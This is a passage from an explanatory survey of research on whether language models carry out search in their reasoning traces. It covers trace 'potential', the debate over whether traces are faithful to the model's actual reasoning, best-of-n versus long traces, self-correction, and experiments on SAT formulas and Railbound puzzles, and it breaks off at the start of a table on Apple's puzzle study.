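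Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 is most accurate when its reasoning is moderately long, and less accurate when it writes much more. The best length varies from problem to problem. Qwen3 and gpt-oss showed the same pattern. This does not prove that the extra text lowers accuracy, because models often write more when they are already stuck.

### Where in the trace the answer is won or lost

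Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, devised a way to measure how much each part of a trace contributes. They cut a trace at some point, let the model finish it many times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. For a problem x with correct answer y* and the first part of a trace c, the potential is

pot(c; x) = P(the model answers y* when it continues from c).

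They used 128 continuations for each cut. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time from scratch and 90% of the time after a certain paragraph, the text up to that point contains something the model usually fails to find. If a step leaves the potential unchanged, it may still be necessary, but the model can reliably produce it again.

The researchers calculated potentials for six models on 2024 AIME problems that each model solved only some of the time. Even in traces that reached the correct answer, the potential often went up and down.

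| Share of correct traces | Sharp rise | Sharp drop | Rise only at the very end | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |

In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to minimise a quantity that depended on the sides of a box. It first tried a standard inequality whose bound was too loose, and the potential dropped sharply. The potential recovered when the model wrote that two sides must be equal, and rose again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The inequality was a dead end in the sense that matters for written search. The model could escape it, as it did here, but on most attempts the unhelpful text made success less likely. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which removing failed branches from partly finished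 traces raised accuracy.

Bachmann and colleagues say such drops are more common in reasoning models, but their figures are mixed. Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a reasoning model, had them more than twice as often as Qwen3-32B.

When the potential rose only at the end of a trace, the model had usually guessed. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long argument that never raised the potential, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that it had not derived it. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from a limited range, so a guess can be correct. In such cases the answer does not depend on the search in the trace.

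The clearest evidence that the content of reasoning matters comes from giving one model another's reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B solved problems it could not solve alone when given the first 20% of a trace from the much larger Qwen3-32B. A partial trace from GPT-OSS-20B, which belongs to a different model family, also helped. Some of the gain may come from the smaller model copying the answer, since a strong model can state its answer early and spend the rest of the trace checking it.

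### The dispute over what traces mean

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop treating the intermediate text that models write as a record of thinking. They consider the habit wishful and say it has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence, and leads to unproductive research. They accept that models do better when they write this text, and they don't object to studying how it helps. They question whether the steps lead to the answer in a logically valid way, and they note that training usually rewards the answer without checking the steps.

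The evidence favours the view that a model's reasoning trace need not be valid for its answer to be right. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in July 2026, describes experiments from Kambhampati's laboratory. Replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid one and then gave the right answer. If Chen and colleagues are right, models playing four-in-a-row similarly wrote out lookahead that they did not use.

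Quanta Magazine also reports a 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had very little effect on the answer, and removing half of the steps hardly hurt performance. This seems to conflict with the four-in-a-row deletions, where removing one branch often changed the move. The rechecking figures could explain the difference. If a trace reaches the same answer eight times, most of the checks can be removed without changing the answer, but the passage where the model first found it is still needed.

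In a 2024 experiment at New York University, researchers replaced a model's written reasoning with rows of dots, and the model still did well. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought means anything. But the dots don't carry results from one step to the next, so this finding probably does not extend to long searches.

The two sides also disagree about the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported while training R1. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a person says "aha" because something has changed in their mind, whereas a model has no such internal state and writing the word only adds a token to its input. The confidence experiments count against the claim that models have no such state, because they found an internal signal that varied during a trace, and changing it changed how likely the models were to write "But" or "Wait".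 Still, a network computes that signal from the text so far, and nobody has shown that "aha" reflects a sudden insight.

Defenders of reasoning traces mostly point to results. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and cited its May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. He also dismissed the well-known negative results from 2025 as the product of a training quirk that has been absent since GPT-5.5.

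Kambhampati accepts the achievements but attributes them to a kind of approximate retrieval, in which the intermediate text makes the right continuation more likely. Correct answers cannot settle this, because a model can reach one through an invalid trace. But an invalid trace does not show that the model computed nothing. Experiments that edit a trace and check whether the answer changes are more informative, and they suggest that models use some of what they write and ignore much of it.

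Nearly all of that evidence comes from open models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw chains of thought. Even for the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Bai and colleagues could analyse only summaries of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, which averaged under 1,000 tokens, so the trees they found may be small because the search was focused or just because the summaries were short. Deleting paragraphs and measuring potential both require the full text and a way to restart the model partway through it, which only the companies that built the strongest models have for those models.

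## Is one long search better than many short attempts?

Drawing many independent attempts works well when each has a fair chance. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so best-of-n succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 81% for p = 0.1 and n = 16. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that a reliable check can pick out a successful one. Countdown meets the second condition, since simple arithmetic shows whether an expression reaches the target.

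If each attempt has probability p of success, an even chance of solving the problem takes about 0.69/p attempts when p is small, which is seven at p = 0.1 and almost 700 at p = 0.001. A model's average score may not show its p on each problem. A model that solves 10% of a test set may have a 10% chance on every problem, or it may always solve the same tenth and never the rest, in which case more samples add nothing. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that sampling usually solves the problems the model was already likely to solve early on, and after that each new one often takes exponentially more computation.

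### What an early check is worth

The longer a solution is, the less likely a single attempt is to succeed. If a solution needs 20 choices and the model gets each one right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. If a perfect check shows after each choice whether it was right, the model can retry that choice until it passes. Each choice then takes two tries on average, so the whole solution takes about 40 tries at single choices.

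Most real checks come between these extremes. If the check comes after every k choices, a block of k passes with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the model makes 20 × 2ᵏ choices on average.

| When the check comes | Choices made on average |
|---|---|
| After every choice | 40 |
| After every 5 choices | 640 |
| After every 10 choices | 20,480 |
| Only at the end | About 21 million |

Search is therefore worthwhile when solutions are long and dead ends can be detected early. If a mistake can be detected only at the end, even exact backtracking makes about a million choices on average. That is about a twentieth of what blind retrying needs, because backtracking never repeats a failed combination and reuses the choices that combinations share.

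### A comparison at equal computation

In April 2025, Qin and colleagues compared written search with best-of-n by training small transformers from scratch. One model learned from transcripts of depth-first searches, including failed branches, much like the Stream of Search models. The other learned only from correct solutions. At test time, the searching model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens, while the solutions-only model drew independent samples and passed if any was right. The researchers compared the two models on 200 new puzzles at equal numbers of arithmetic operations.

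| | Countdown, four numbers | Sudoku, about 20 of 81 cells given |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 17 million parameters | 38 million parameters |
| Puzzles solved by the program behind the transcripts | 57% | 98% |
| Moves in a solution | 3 | 50 to 60 |
| Better at equal computation | Solutions only, with best-of-n | Written search |

On Countdown, the solutions-only model was more accurate than the searching model at every computation budget. Its accuracy rose by a steady amount each time the computation doubled, while the searching model gained less and less from longer traces.

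One reason is that the computation for attention grows with the square of a trace's length, while the rest grows only in proportion to the length. By the formula the researchers used, the Countdown model needs about 40% more computation for a single 4,096-token trace than for eight 512-token attempts. That is only about half a doubling, so it explains just part of the gap. The difference is much larger for longer traces. In this small model, attention makes up half the total computation at about 8,700 tokens, and its share keeps growing with length. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) calls this quadratic growth a fundamental limit on very long single traces and proposes a method that keeps the computation for each new token constant.

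The searching model also copied a poor search order. Qin and colleagues counted how many wrong final results each model reached before it found a solution. The searching model made its mistakes on roughly the same puzzles as the depth-first program, because next-token training taught it to follow the program's wrong turns as well as its right ones. The solutions-only model solved a quite different set of puzzles, most of them within ten attempts. On Countdown, the searching model's accuracy stayed flat across four sizes from 3 million to 144 million parameters, close to the limit set by its training transcripts, while the solutions-only model kept improving. On Sudoku, the transcripts were nearly always successful, so the searching model had room to improve and did so with size.

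Its traces were also longer than necessary. The researchers trained another model on transcripts that left out the last step of each branch, so it had to work out that step without writing it. With the longest traces, the original model solved 102 of the 200 puzzles and the terser one solved 124, about as many as the solutions-only model. The terser model missed 19 puzzles that the original had solved. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, though less.

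### Depth, or early warning?

Qin and colleagues attribute the opposite results on the two games to the depth of the search tree, and tested this explanation by changing both games. In "stacked" Countdown, the player must reach a partial goal with the first four numbers and then the final target with the rest. This doubles the tree's depth without widening it as much as eight free numbers would. The solutions-only model's lead shrank sharply, and written search did better at some budgets. The researchers also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The advantage of written search then shrank for the 38-million-parameter models, but the trend was unclear for the 17-million-parameter ones.

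The arithmetic above suggests that depth is only part of the explanation, and that how early a mistake shows also matters. A wrong digit in Sudoku often leaves some cell without a legal digit within a few moves, whereas a wrong first move in Countdown usually shows only when one number is left. Stacking added an early check as well as depth, because the model can compare its progress with the partial goal halfway through. A searching model can then keep a correct first half while it works on the second, but an independent sample has to get both right in one attempt, so a 50% chance on each half becomes 25% on the whole.

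### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers then trained both Countdown models further with reinforcement learning, using the same puzzles and rewarding correct answers. The searching model improved at every budget. With the longest traces it solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, about as many as the solutions-only model had solved by sampling before this stage. The program it had learned from solved 57%. The searching model's mistakes also became less like the program's, so it was no longer simply copying.

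After reinforcement learning, the solutions-only model was much better on its first try. The paper gives its first-try accuracy as both 42.5% and 82 of 200 puzzles, which is 41%. But before this training, the model could already solve all 82 within 64 samples. The training made occasional successes reliable and removed the variety that makes sampling useful. Further samples added little because the chance p of solving each puzzle in one sample had moved towards either 0 or 1.

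Both models therefore improved, but only the searching one could still find more solutions with more computation. Commercial reasoning models have already been through reinforcement learning, so if the same thing happens to them, more samples will help less than you would expect from their average scores.

### Longer traces or more samples in large models

Results on large models conflict, partly because researchers lengthen the trace in different ways. *L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to write traces of a requested length. With the same number of tokens, one longer trace almost always beat a majority vote over several shorter ones, although voting raised some models' accuracy by more than 10%.

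*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the reverse on mathematics with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Splitting the budget among parallel traces gave about 22% higher accuracy than extending one trace with "Wait" and an instruction to think more. The two findings are compatible because the first model had learned how to use a longer trace, while the second was pushed to continue after it had settled on an answer. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that such rechecks mostly end at the same answer.

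Models that do not reason at length by default seem to gain most from working in sequence. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that, for one such version of Qwen3 on graduate-level science questions, repeated refinement beat voting by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, on tasks with many consecutive steps, voting over answers given without reasoning helped Gemma3 12B slightly, but far less than a chain of thought with the same number of tokens.

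Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, explain why short traces sometimes cannot make up for a long one. Their task gives the model a graph, a starting point and two possible goals, exactly one of which is reachable. The route runs through a row of junctions. From each junction a short path and a long path lead to the next, and a third path is a dead end. A model that cannot see far ahead has to guess at every junction. Guessing at random follows the shortest route through d stages with probability

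1 / (3 × 4^(d−1)),

which is 1 in 48 for three stages and 1 in 768 for five. Each extra stage multiplies the number of samples by four, but lengthens a written search by only a few steps.

Small models trained from scratch fit this pattern. On five-stage graphs, a model trained on depth-first transcripts always produced a valid route, while one trained on shortest routes scored 0.0%. Repeated sampling from the models trained on short traces improved results at exactly the rate the best-of-n formula predicts. Three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, tested on a two-stage version, did no better than guessing until their traces reached about a thousand tokens. Voting over many traces helped only above that length.

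They also prove a general version of the result. If TC0 does not contain all of LOGSPACE, as theorists believe, a majority vote over polynomially many traces of constant length does no better than a coin toss on large graphs. A constant-depth circuit can simulate all the short traces and count the votes, so voting adds no sequential computation. But the proof does not cover traces long enough to solve the problem some of the time, which is the usual case in practice.

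### Starting again with the last answer in view

A system can also ask a model for a second answer with the first still in its context. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared up to eight such rounds with up to eight independent samples. They tested Gemini 2.5 and several open reasoning models on competition mathematics and programming. Independent samples did better on both.

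The researchers looked for the cause by removing the differences between the two methods one at a time. They let the sequential rounds use the same vote or tests to choose a final answer, which narrowed the gap on programming but didn't close it. They then checked whether a long context was to blame by putting up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63% of the programming problems with this code and 62% without it, so length alone did not hurt performance.

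The remaining explanation was the content of the earlier answers. When models could see those answers, they wrote much shorter reasoning, averaging under 2,000 tokens in one setting, and their solutions were more alike. On a problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in its seventh solution and then repeated almost the same argument in its eighth. Attention patterns showed that the model copied from its previous answers whether they were right or wrong. A failed branch causes the same problem within a single reasoning trace.

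With outside feedback, sequential rounds caught up with independent samples for two of three models, though the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, still lagged. The feedback was the actual error for every failed test, including the hidden tests used for grading. Users don't have those tests, so the result shows what a model could do with good feedback rather than alone. The comparison also counted solutions rather than tokens. Later rounds were shorter, so with equal numbers of tokens the advantage of independent samples may be smaller than it looks.

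### Choosing among the samples

Best-of-n has its own weak point, which is the choice. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured it in October 2026 with five inexpensive reasoning models on 350 tasks. They charged for every model call, including those that judged the samples, and split the chance of success into two factors:

P(success) = P(some sample is right) × P(a right one is chosen, given that there is one).

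Qwen3-Next-80B solved 31 of 60 mathematics problems with a single attempt. When it sampled three answers per problem, at least one was right on 38 problems, but when it read its own samples and picked one, it submitted only 30 right answers.

Programming tasks come with example inputs and outputs, so a system can run each candidate program and keep the one that passes the most examples. Of 500 sets of three programs, 457 contained a correct one, and this rule found it in 453. When the same model judged the programs instead, only 376 submissions were correct, mostly because the judging stage often returned no usable choice. Falling back on the first program in those cases raised the figure to 437. Running the examples was therefore more accurate than the model's own judgment and took less computation.

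Sampling a weak model several times can also cost more than asking a stronger model once, and solve fewer problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of the 60 mathematics problems in one attempt and 52 with three samples and a judge, which cost $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in one attempt at $0.103 per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, about half as much, Flash was cheaper but still less accurate.

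### Correcting an answer without outside help

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model criticising and revising its own answer without tools, other models or people. Gains that depend on outside feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. The earlier evidence is mixed, and the paper argues that the effect depends on the task, for instance on whether the model can test an answer against explicit constraints.

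Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows why revision so often disappoints. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − pd,

which is positive only when p is less than r/(r + d). If revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it helps only while first-try accuracy is below 80%. The better a model already is, the less often it should touch its answer.

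In their tests, one round of criticism and revision barely changed accuracy. Averaged over the two models with enough context to try it, accuracy rose by 0.8 points in mathematics and fell by 0.5 in programming, both within the noise. When a model was acting in simulated phone apps, where it cannot undo a step, stopping to review its own progress hurt performance. Flash completed 55 of 160 tasks with these reviews, down from 78 without them.

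*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports more hopeful results. It measures whether models recover from mistakes in their own text, and adding one word greatly improved recovery.

| Model without long reasoning | Score | Score after adding "Wait" | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.567 | 0.902 | 0.908 |
| phi-4 | 0.325 | 0.701 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.117 | 0.868 | 0.843 |
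| Qwen3-32B | 0.045 | 0.793 | 0.894 |

The models could evidently correct the mistake and failed only because they did not routinely look for it. But this test always gives them a mistake to repair, so p is zero and doubting the answer can only help. In ordinary use many first answers are right, and a model that doubts them all will change some of them to wrong ones.

### Threads that branch and merge

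A model can also combine the two approaches by deciding when to split its work. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a 228-million-parameter model to do this on Countdown. At any point, the main thread can start several child threads, giving each a short description of its part of the search. The children run at the same time and cannot see each other's work. A child that finds a solution returns only the solution path, and one that fails returns none of its search. The main thread then continues from its earlier text plus those messages, so the children's failed branches never enter its context.

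After reinforcement learning, the threaded model solved 83.4% of puzzles with a 4,096-token window, compared with 60.0% for a model that wrote its whole search in one trace. Before reinforcement learning, when both methods used 20,000 tokens in total, threads solved 80.1% and a vote over seven single traces solved 66.6%. Below about 4,000 total tokens, threads did worse because managing them uses some of the tokens.

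Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from using more threads. The model went from 6.1 child threads per puzzle to 8.2, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.4%. When the researchers made it use ten threads, its accuracy was 83.2% before reinforcement learning and 83.3% after, so it had learned to search more widely but not to choose its branches better. Pan and colleagues compared their threaded models only with models trained on search transcripts. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained only on solutions, with best-of-n sampling, would have been a stronger baseline on Countdown.

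Threads have so far made larger models faster but not more accurate. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to split parts of its mathematical reasoning into independent subtasks. The model averaged 71.9% over six tests, compared with 72.2% for a version trained to reason in a single line. The longest chain of tokens that had to be generated in sequence shrank from 15,100 to 13,200. On 50 problems, the average wait fell from 162 seconds to 142 with four graphics processors instead of one. The software puts the full text of every thread back into the main context, so the method doesn't save space there.

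Google credits parallel reasoning for the high scores of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which explores several hypotheses at once, but this is a company's explanation of its product, not a controlled comparison. Parallel paths are worth the extra compute only if they differ, so *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) adds a reward for variety among the paths a model opens within one trace. Qin and colleagues' solutions-only model lost variety when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

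## Do problems that need more search give models more trouble?

A search program may take a couple of wrong turns on one 3-SAT formula and thousands on another of the same size. Researchers use counts of these wrong turns to look for search in models whose reasoning they cannot read. If a model searches as the program does, it should make more mistakes, or write longer traces, on the formulas that take the program longest.

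The test can wrongly suggest that a model searches, because formulas that need a long search may also be longer to read, and a model could fail on them for that reason alone. It can also miss a model that searches by a different method from the program's, since different formulas would be hard for that model.

### Where solvers work hardest

Programs that solve 3-SAT add unit propagation and clause learning to plain backtracking. Unit propagation fills in forced values, a step that Phua and colleagues left to ordinary code. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (2020) presents unit propagation as the main improvement in DPLL, the classic backtracking procedure for 3-SAT formulas. A contradiction between forced values is called a conflict.

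Clause learning stops a search program from repeating a conflict. Suppose a formula leads to a conflict whenever a and b are both true. The program sets a to true, makes three unrelated choices and then sets b to true. A plain backtracking program undoes b, but it meets the same conflict every time it changes one of the unrelated choices and sets b to true again. A program with clause learning traces the conflict to a and b, adds the condition "not a, or not b", and never sets both to true again. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) credits this technique with a considerable gain in speed.

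A solver's work on a random formula depends mainly on the number of conditions per variable. With few conditions, many settings succeed and the solver soon finds one. With many, contradictions appear after a few choices and the solver can quickly rule out every setting. Solvers need the most steps at about 4.26 conditions per variable, which is about 320 conditions for 75 variables. Roughly half of all random formulas at that ratio have a solution, and branches tend to run deep before they fail.

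### Right on both formulas of a pair

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (July 2026), Zhang, Chen and Chen looked for this peak in twelve models, including GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. They gave the models formulas with 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 conditions per variable. The models had to say whether each formula had a solution, give one if so, and report how many branches and conflicts they had gone through.

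The solver's median number of branches peaked near the threshold. The counts the models reported stayed low or jumped around, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose sharply, but its verdicts were poor. Nobody could check these counts against the models' reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues treat them as a by-product of the generated text, so the missing peak is weak evidence about whether the models searched.

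Most models kept answering "satisfiable" as the number of conditions per variable rose, so they were almost always right at 3.5 and almost always wrong from 5.0 upwards. A model that gives every formula the same answer cannot show a peak of difficulty at the threshold. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as conditions were added, but this drop came later and was more gradual than the drop in the share of formulas that were actually satisfiable.

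Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the scoring. They took formulas with no solution and made one small edit to each, such as reversing part of a condition or deleting a condition, that allowed the solver to find a solution. The original and edited formulas look almost the same and have almost the same density. A model scores only if it classifies both correctly.

| Way of answering | Ordinary accuracy | Pairs with both right |
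|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 25% |
| Always right on satisfiable formulas, right on 60% of the others | 80% | 60% |

On formulas with five to ten variables, the models did well even by this standard. By 25 variables, models without long reasoning typically got fewer than 20% of pairs right, although their ordinary accuracy was still around 50%. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right at 25 variables and 35% at 50. Only about a fifth of its runs at 50 variables finished before the time limit, so the 35% must refer to finished runs. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the study, but it is now several versions behind OpenAI's latest.

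In 2-SAT, each condition has two parts, and a program can solve any formula in time proportional to its length. GPT-5's pair score stayed high on 2-SAT formulas with up to 50 variables, so a large number of variables alone was not enough to make it fail. This is the study's best evidence that search matters, although 2-SAT conditions are also shorter to read. The researchers also rewrote the 3-SAT formulas as an equivalent puzzle about choosing points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. At 25 variables, GPT-5's score fell from 79% on the formulas to about 27% on the puzzle, so the way a problem is written also matters a great deal.

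Formulas without a solution should be harder for any search procedure, because it has to rule out every branch. *SATBench* (2025) tested models on word puzzles built from logical formulas. On the hard puzzles, models averaged 67.3% accuracy when a solution existed and 39.3% when none did. A habit of answering "satisfiable" would produce the same gap, so we can't tell from this result whether the extra search caused it.

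### A dip at ten variables

Accuracy does dip near the threshold on smaller formulas. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, April 2025) tested models on formulas with up to ten variables, some phrased as choosing a menu to suit a group of diners. The models had to find a solution or state that none existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the threshold, but their accuracy dropped to about 10% near it.

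This alone would not prove that models other than DeepSeek-R1 searched. Their accuracy rose with the share of possible settings that satisfied the formula, as it would for someone making good guesses. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did not depend on that share. The model also wrote longer traces near the threshold and scored higher in the hard region than the other models did in the easy regions.

R1's traces also resembled a solver's. It looked for forced values, preferred variables that appeared often, and, when it reached a contradiction, went back to the choice that had caused it. But it made mistakes that a solver never makes. After going back, it sometimes treated a variable it had just unset as still set. In one case it considered only 47 of 48 conditions. It also declared a formula unsatisfiable before it had explored the whole tree.

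The difference in formula size can reconcile the two studies. A ten-variable formula has only 1,024 possible settings, few enough for a reasoning model to get through a useful part of the search. At 75 variables, most of the models could no longer tell formulas apart, so their performance had no room to drop.

### The same density, a different search

Random formulas are also a flawed test because their density is visible without search and predicts the answer well except near the threshold. A model that guessed from density would do worst near the threshold, where solvers also have to work hardest.

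*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) presents formulas for which this link does not hold. Each formula describes a network of points and lines. Each line is on or off, and each point must have either an odd or an even number of its lines on. Each line that is on is counted at both ends, so the total over all points is always even. If an odd number of points must have an odd count, the total would have to be odd, so no setting works.

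In the formula, a point with three lines gives four conditions, each excluding one wrong combination. A network of V such points has 1.5V lines, each of them a variable, so there are 4V/1.5V, or about 2.67, conditions per variable. This density is nearly the same for a ladder and for an expander, a network in which every group of points has many lines to the rest, but the search is very different. A solver can work through a ladder from one end to the other while keeping track of only a few facts. On an expander, any partial total involves many lines, and the shortest proof of the kind these solvers build grows exponentially with the size of the network.

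At about 60 variables, the expanders caused the solver 51 times as many conflicts on average as the ladders. But Verma compared the models' accuracy on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because larger ones were too hard for them. At 12 to 24 variables, the expanders caused only about 3.5 times as many conflicts as the ladders, so that comparison did not test the models on the 51-fold difference.

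| Formulas | Solver's conflicts (median, about 24 variables) | Llama 3.3 right | Llama 4 right | Mistral 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with a solution | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Random, no solution, six conditions per variable | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Ladder, no solution | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander, no solution | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |

If accuracy followed solver effort, it would fall from the top of the table to the bottom. Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on ladders than on expanders and Mistral 3 did 17 points better, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. Combined, the difference was under two points. The dense random formulas are the easiest unsolvable ones for the solver, yet the models did badly on them. (Mistral 3's low score in the first row comes mostly from answers that contained no verdict.)

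Verma also tested pigeonhole formulas, which make the impossible claim that some number of pigeons can each have their own hole when there is one hole too few. Renaming the variables and shuffling the order does not change the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 got all five standard versions right but only 6.7% of the renamed ones, while Llama 4 got nearly all of them wrong in either form. Recognising a famous formula can explain only part of Llama 3.3's drop, because the model wrongly rejected only 19% of solvable formulas that resembled pigeonhole ones, though this was more than the 2% of random solvable formulas it rejected.

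These results are strong evidence against search in the three models, but that is less surprising given the length of their answers. Llama 3.3 typically wrote about 555 tokens per answer, while the solver ran into 113 conflicts on a typical 24-variable expander formula. That would leave the model about five tokens per conflict. None of the three was a long-reasoning model. Verma also tried a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, but it gave no verdict on 78% of the formulas.

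One test measured how much a second reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, writes. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, the opposite of the solver's order. On larger formulas with twice the limit, it wrote more on expanders, but the difference was within the noise. On the dense random formulas, every answer reached the 16,384-token limit, and almost all were wrong. One plausible reason is that a 24-variable formula of this kind has 144 conditions, compared with 64 for an expander. The solver checks them with very little computation, while a model has to find each one in its context.

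Solver effort also depends on the method. Anyone who noticed the odd and even demands could add them up and settle the ladder and the expander equally fast. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that these formulas defeat both solvers and language models because nothing in the text indicates that the many small conditions add up to a rule about odd and even totals. That fits Verma's results reasonably well, since a model that misses the rule will do badly on both kinds of network. The accuracy figures are also limited because a model can guess a bare verdict correctly.

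### GPT-5 follows a textbook procedure

Reading what a model writes gives more direct evidence, but only from a small number of cases. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-5 solving a formula with 12 variables and 52 conditions, or 4.33 per variable, very close to the threshold. In its answer, GPT-5 names the DPLL procedure and lists the steps. It sets the forced variables, then those that appear with only one sign, and then tries the rest in turn, starting with the first variable as true.

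This looks like search, but in the first step GPT-5 names two conditions that contain a single variable each, and a formula made only of three-part conditions has none. The same point appears in one of R1's traces that Hazra and colleagues examined. Either the BeyondBench formula was not pure 3-SAT, or GPT-5 described the procedure without following it. The published text is also an abridged final answer, and GPT-5's actual reasoning is hidden. This example shows that GPT-5 can describe a search, but not that it reached its verdict by searching.

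In another BeyondBench case, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B filled 28 of the 45 empty cells in a Sudoku, then reached a cell with two candidates. It explored both and kept the one that seemed cleaner. Later it found two 1s in the same row and tried to backtrack, but could no longer separate the digits it had established from those that depended on the guess. The non-thinking version filled 12 cells before its first mistake and never backtracked.

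### Rail puzzles sorted by search effort

The clearest link between search effort and failure comes from newer models. In *Seeing Is Not Planning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested them in November 2026 on puzzles modelled on the game Railbound. The model sees a picture of a board and adds a limited number of track pieces so that several cars reach an engine in the right order. It submits the whole layout at once, and a simulator moves all the cars together. After a failure, the model sees what went wrong and may try again, up to five attempts in total.

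An exact search program solved the same puzzles, and the researchers counted its nodes, the pieces it tried in empty cells before finding a solution. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved within five attempts.

| Nodes the solver needed | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 98.2% | 67.7% | 94.5% | 25.4% | 68.4% |
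| 1,000 to 100,000 | 88.3% | 28.0% | 74.3% | 3.0% | 28.0% |
| Over 100,000 | 55.9% | 10.8% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 15.7% |

All five models got worse as the solver's search got longer. Lucky guesses almost never work in this design (18 of 200,000 random layouts solved their puzzle), so it avoids the main weakness of the 3-SAT verdicts. Puzzles with longer searches also tend to have bigger boards and more cars, but search effort still predicted failure for every model after Li and colleagues controlled for such differences. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the node count cut the odds of success by about two-thirds.

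GPT-6.1 Terra also had more trouble when the cars' routes overlapped more. Among puzzles of medium search effort, it solved 76% when the routes shared at most two cells of track and 4% when they shared more than twelve. Keeping several moving cars consistent with one another is evidently hard for a model, and the node count does not measure that difficulty.

Terra could usually work out what a given layout would do. On 180 puzzles, it correctly predicted the state of the board at four later moments in 91.3% of cases when given a correct layout as text, but only 22.8% of its own first layouts worked. After seeing how a layout failed, it removed the reported fault in 175 of 417 first revisions but solved the puzzle in only 43. It tended to patch the place where the run had failed, whereas a backtracking program would return to the choice that caused the failure.

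The token counts make it unlikely that any of these models search the way the solver does. On a separate set of 200 puzzles that each took the solver more than 100,000 nodes, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 59.5% and wrote about 80,000 tokens per puzzle on average, counting all its attempts. That is less than one token per node, so it must have ruled out most placements without writing about them. Its success therefore depends at least as much on judging which pieces are worth considering as on trying them out in text.

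## How large a search can models carry out in text alone?

A model can leave most of a search unwritten, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on the rail puzzles, but it must write out the solution and get every move right. A model can therefore fail a puzzle because the solution is long or because finding it takes a lot of search. A much-publicised dispute that began in June 2025 was largely about which of these explained models' failures.

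### Four puzzles that grow

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested models on four puzzles that can be enlarged one piece at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
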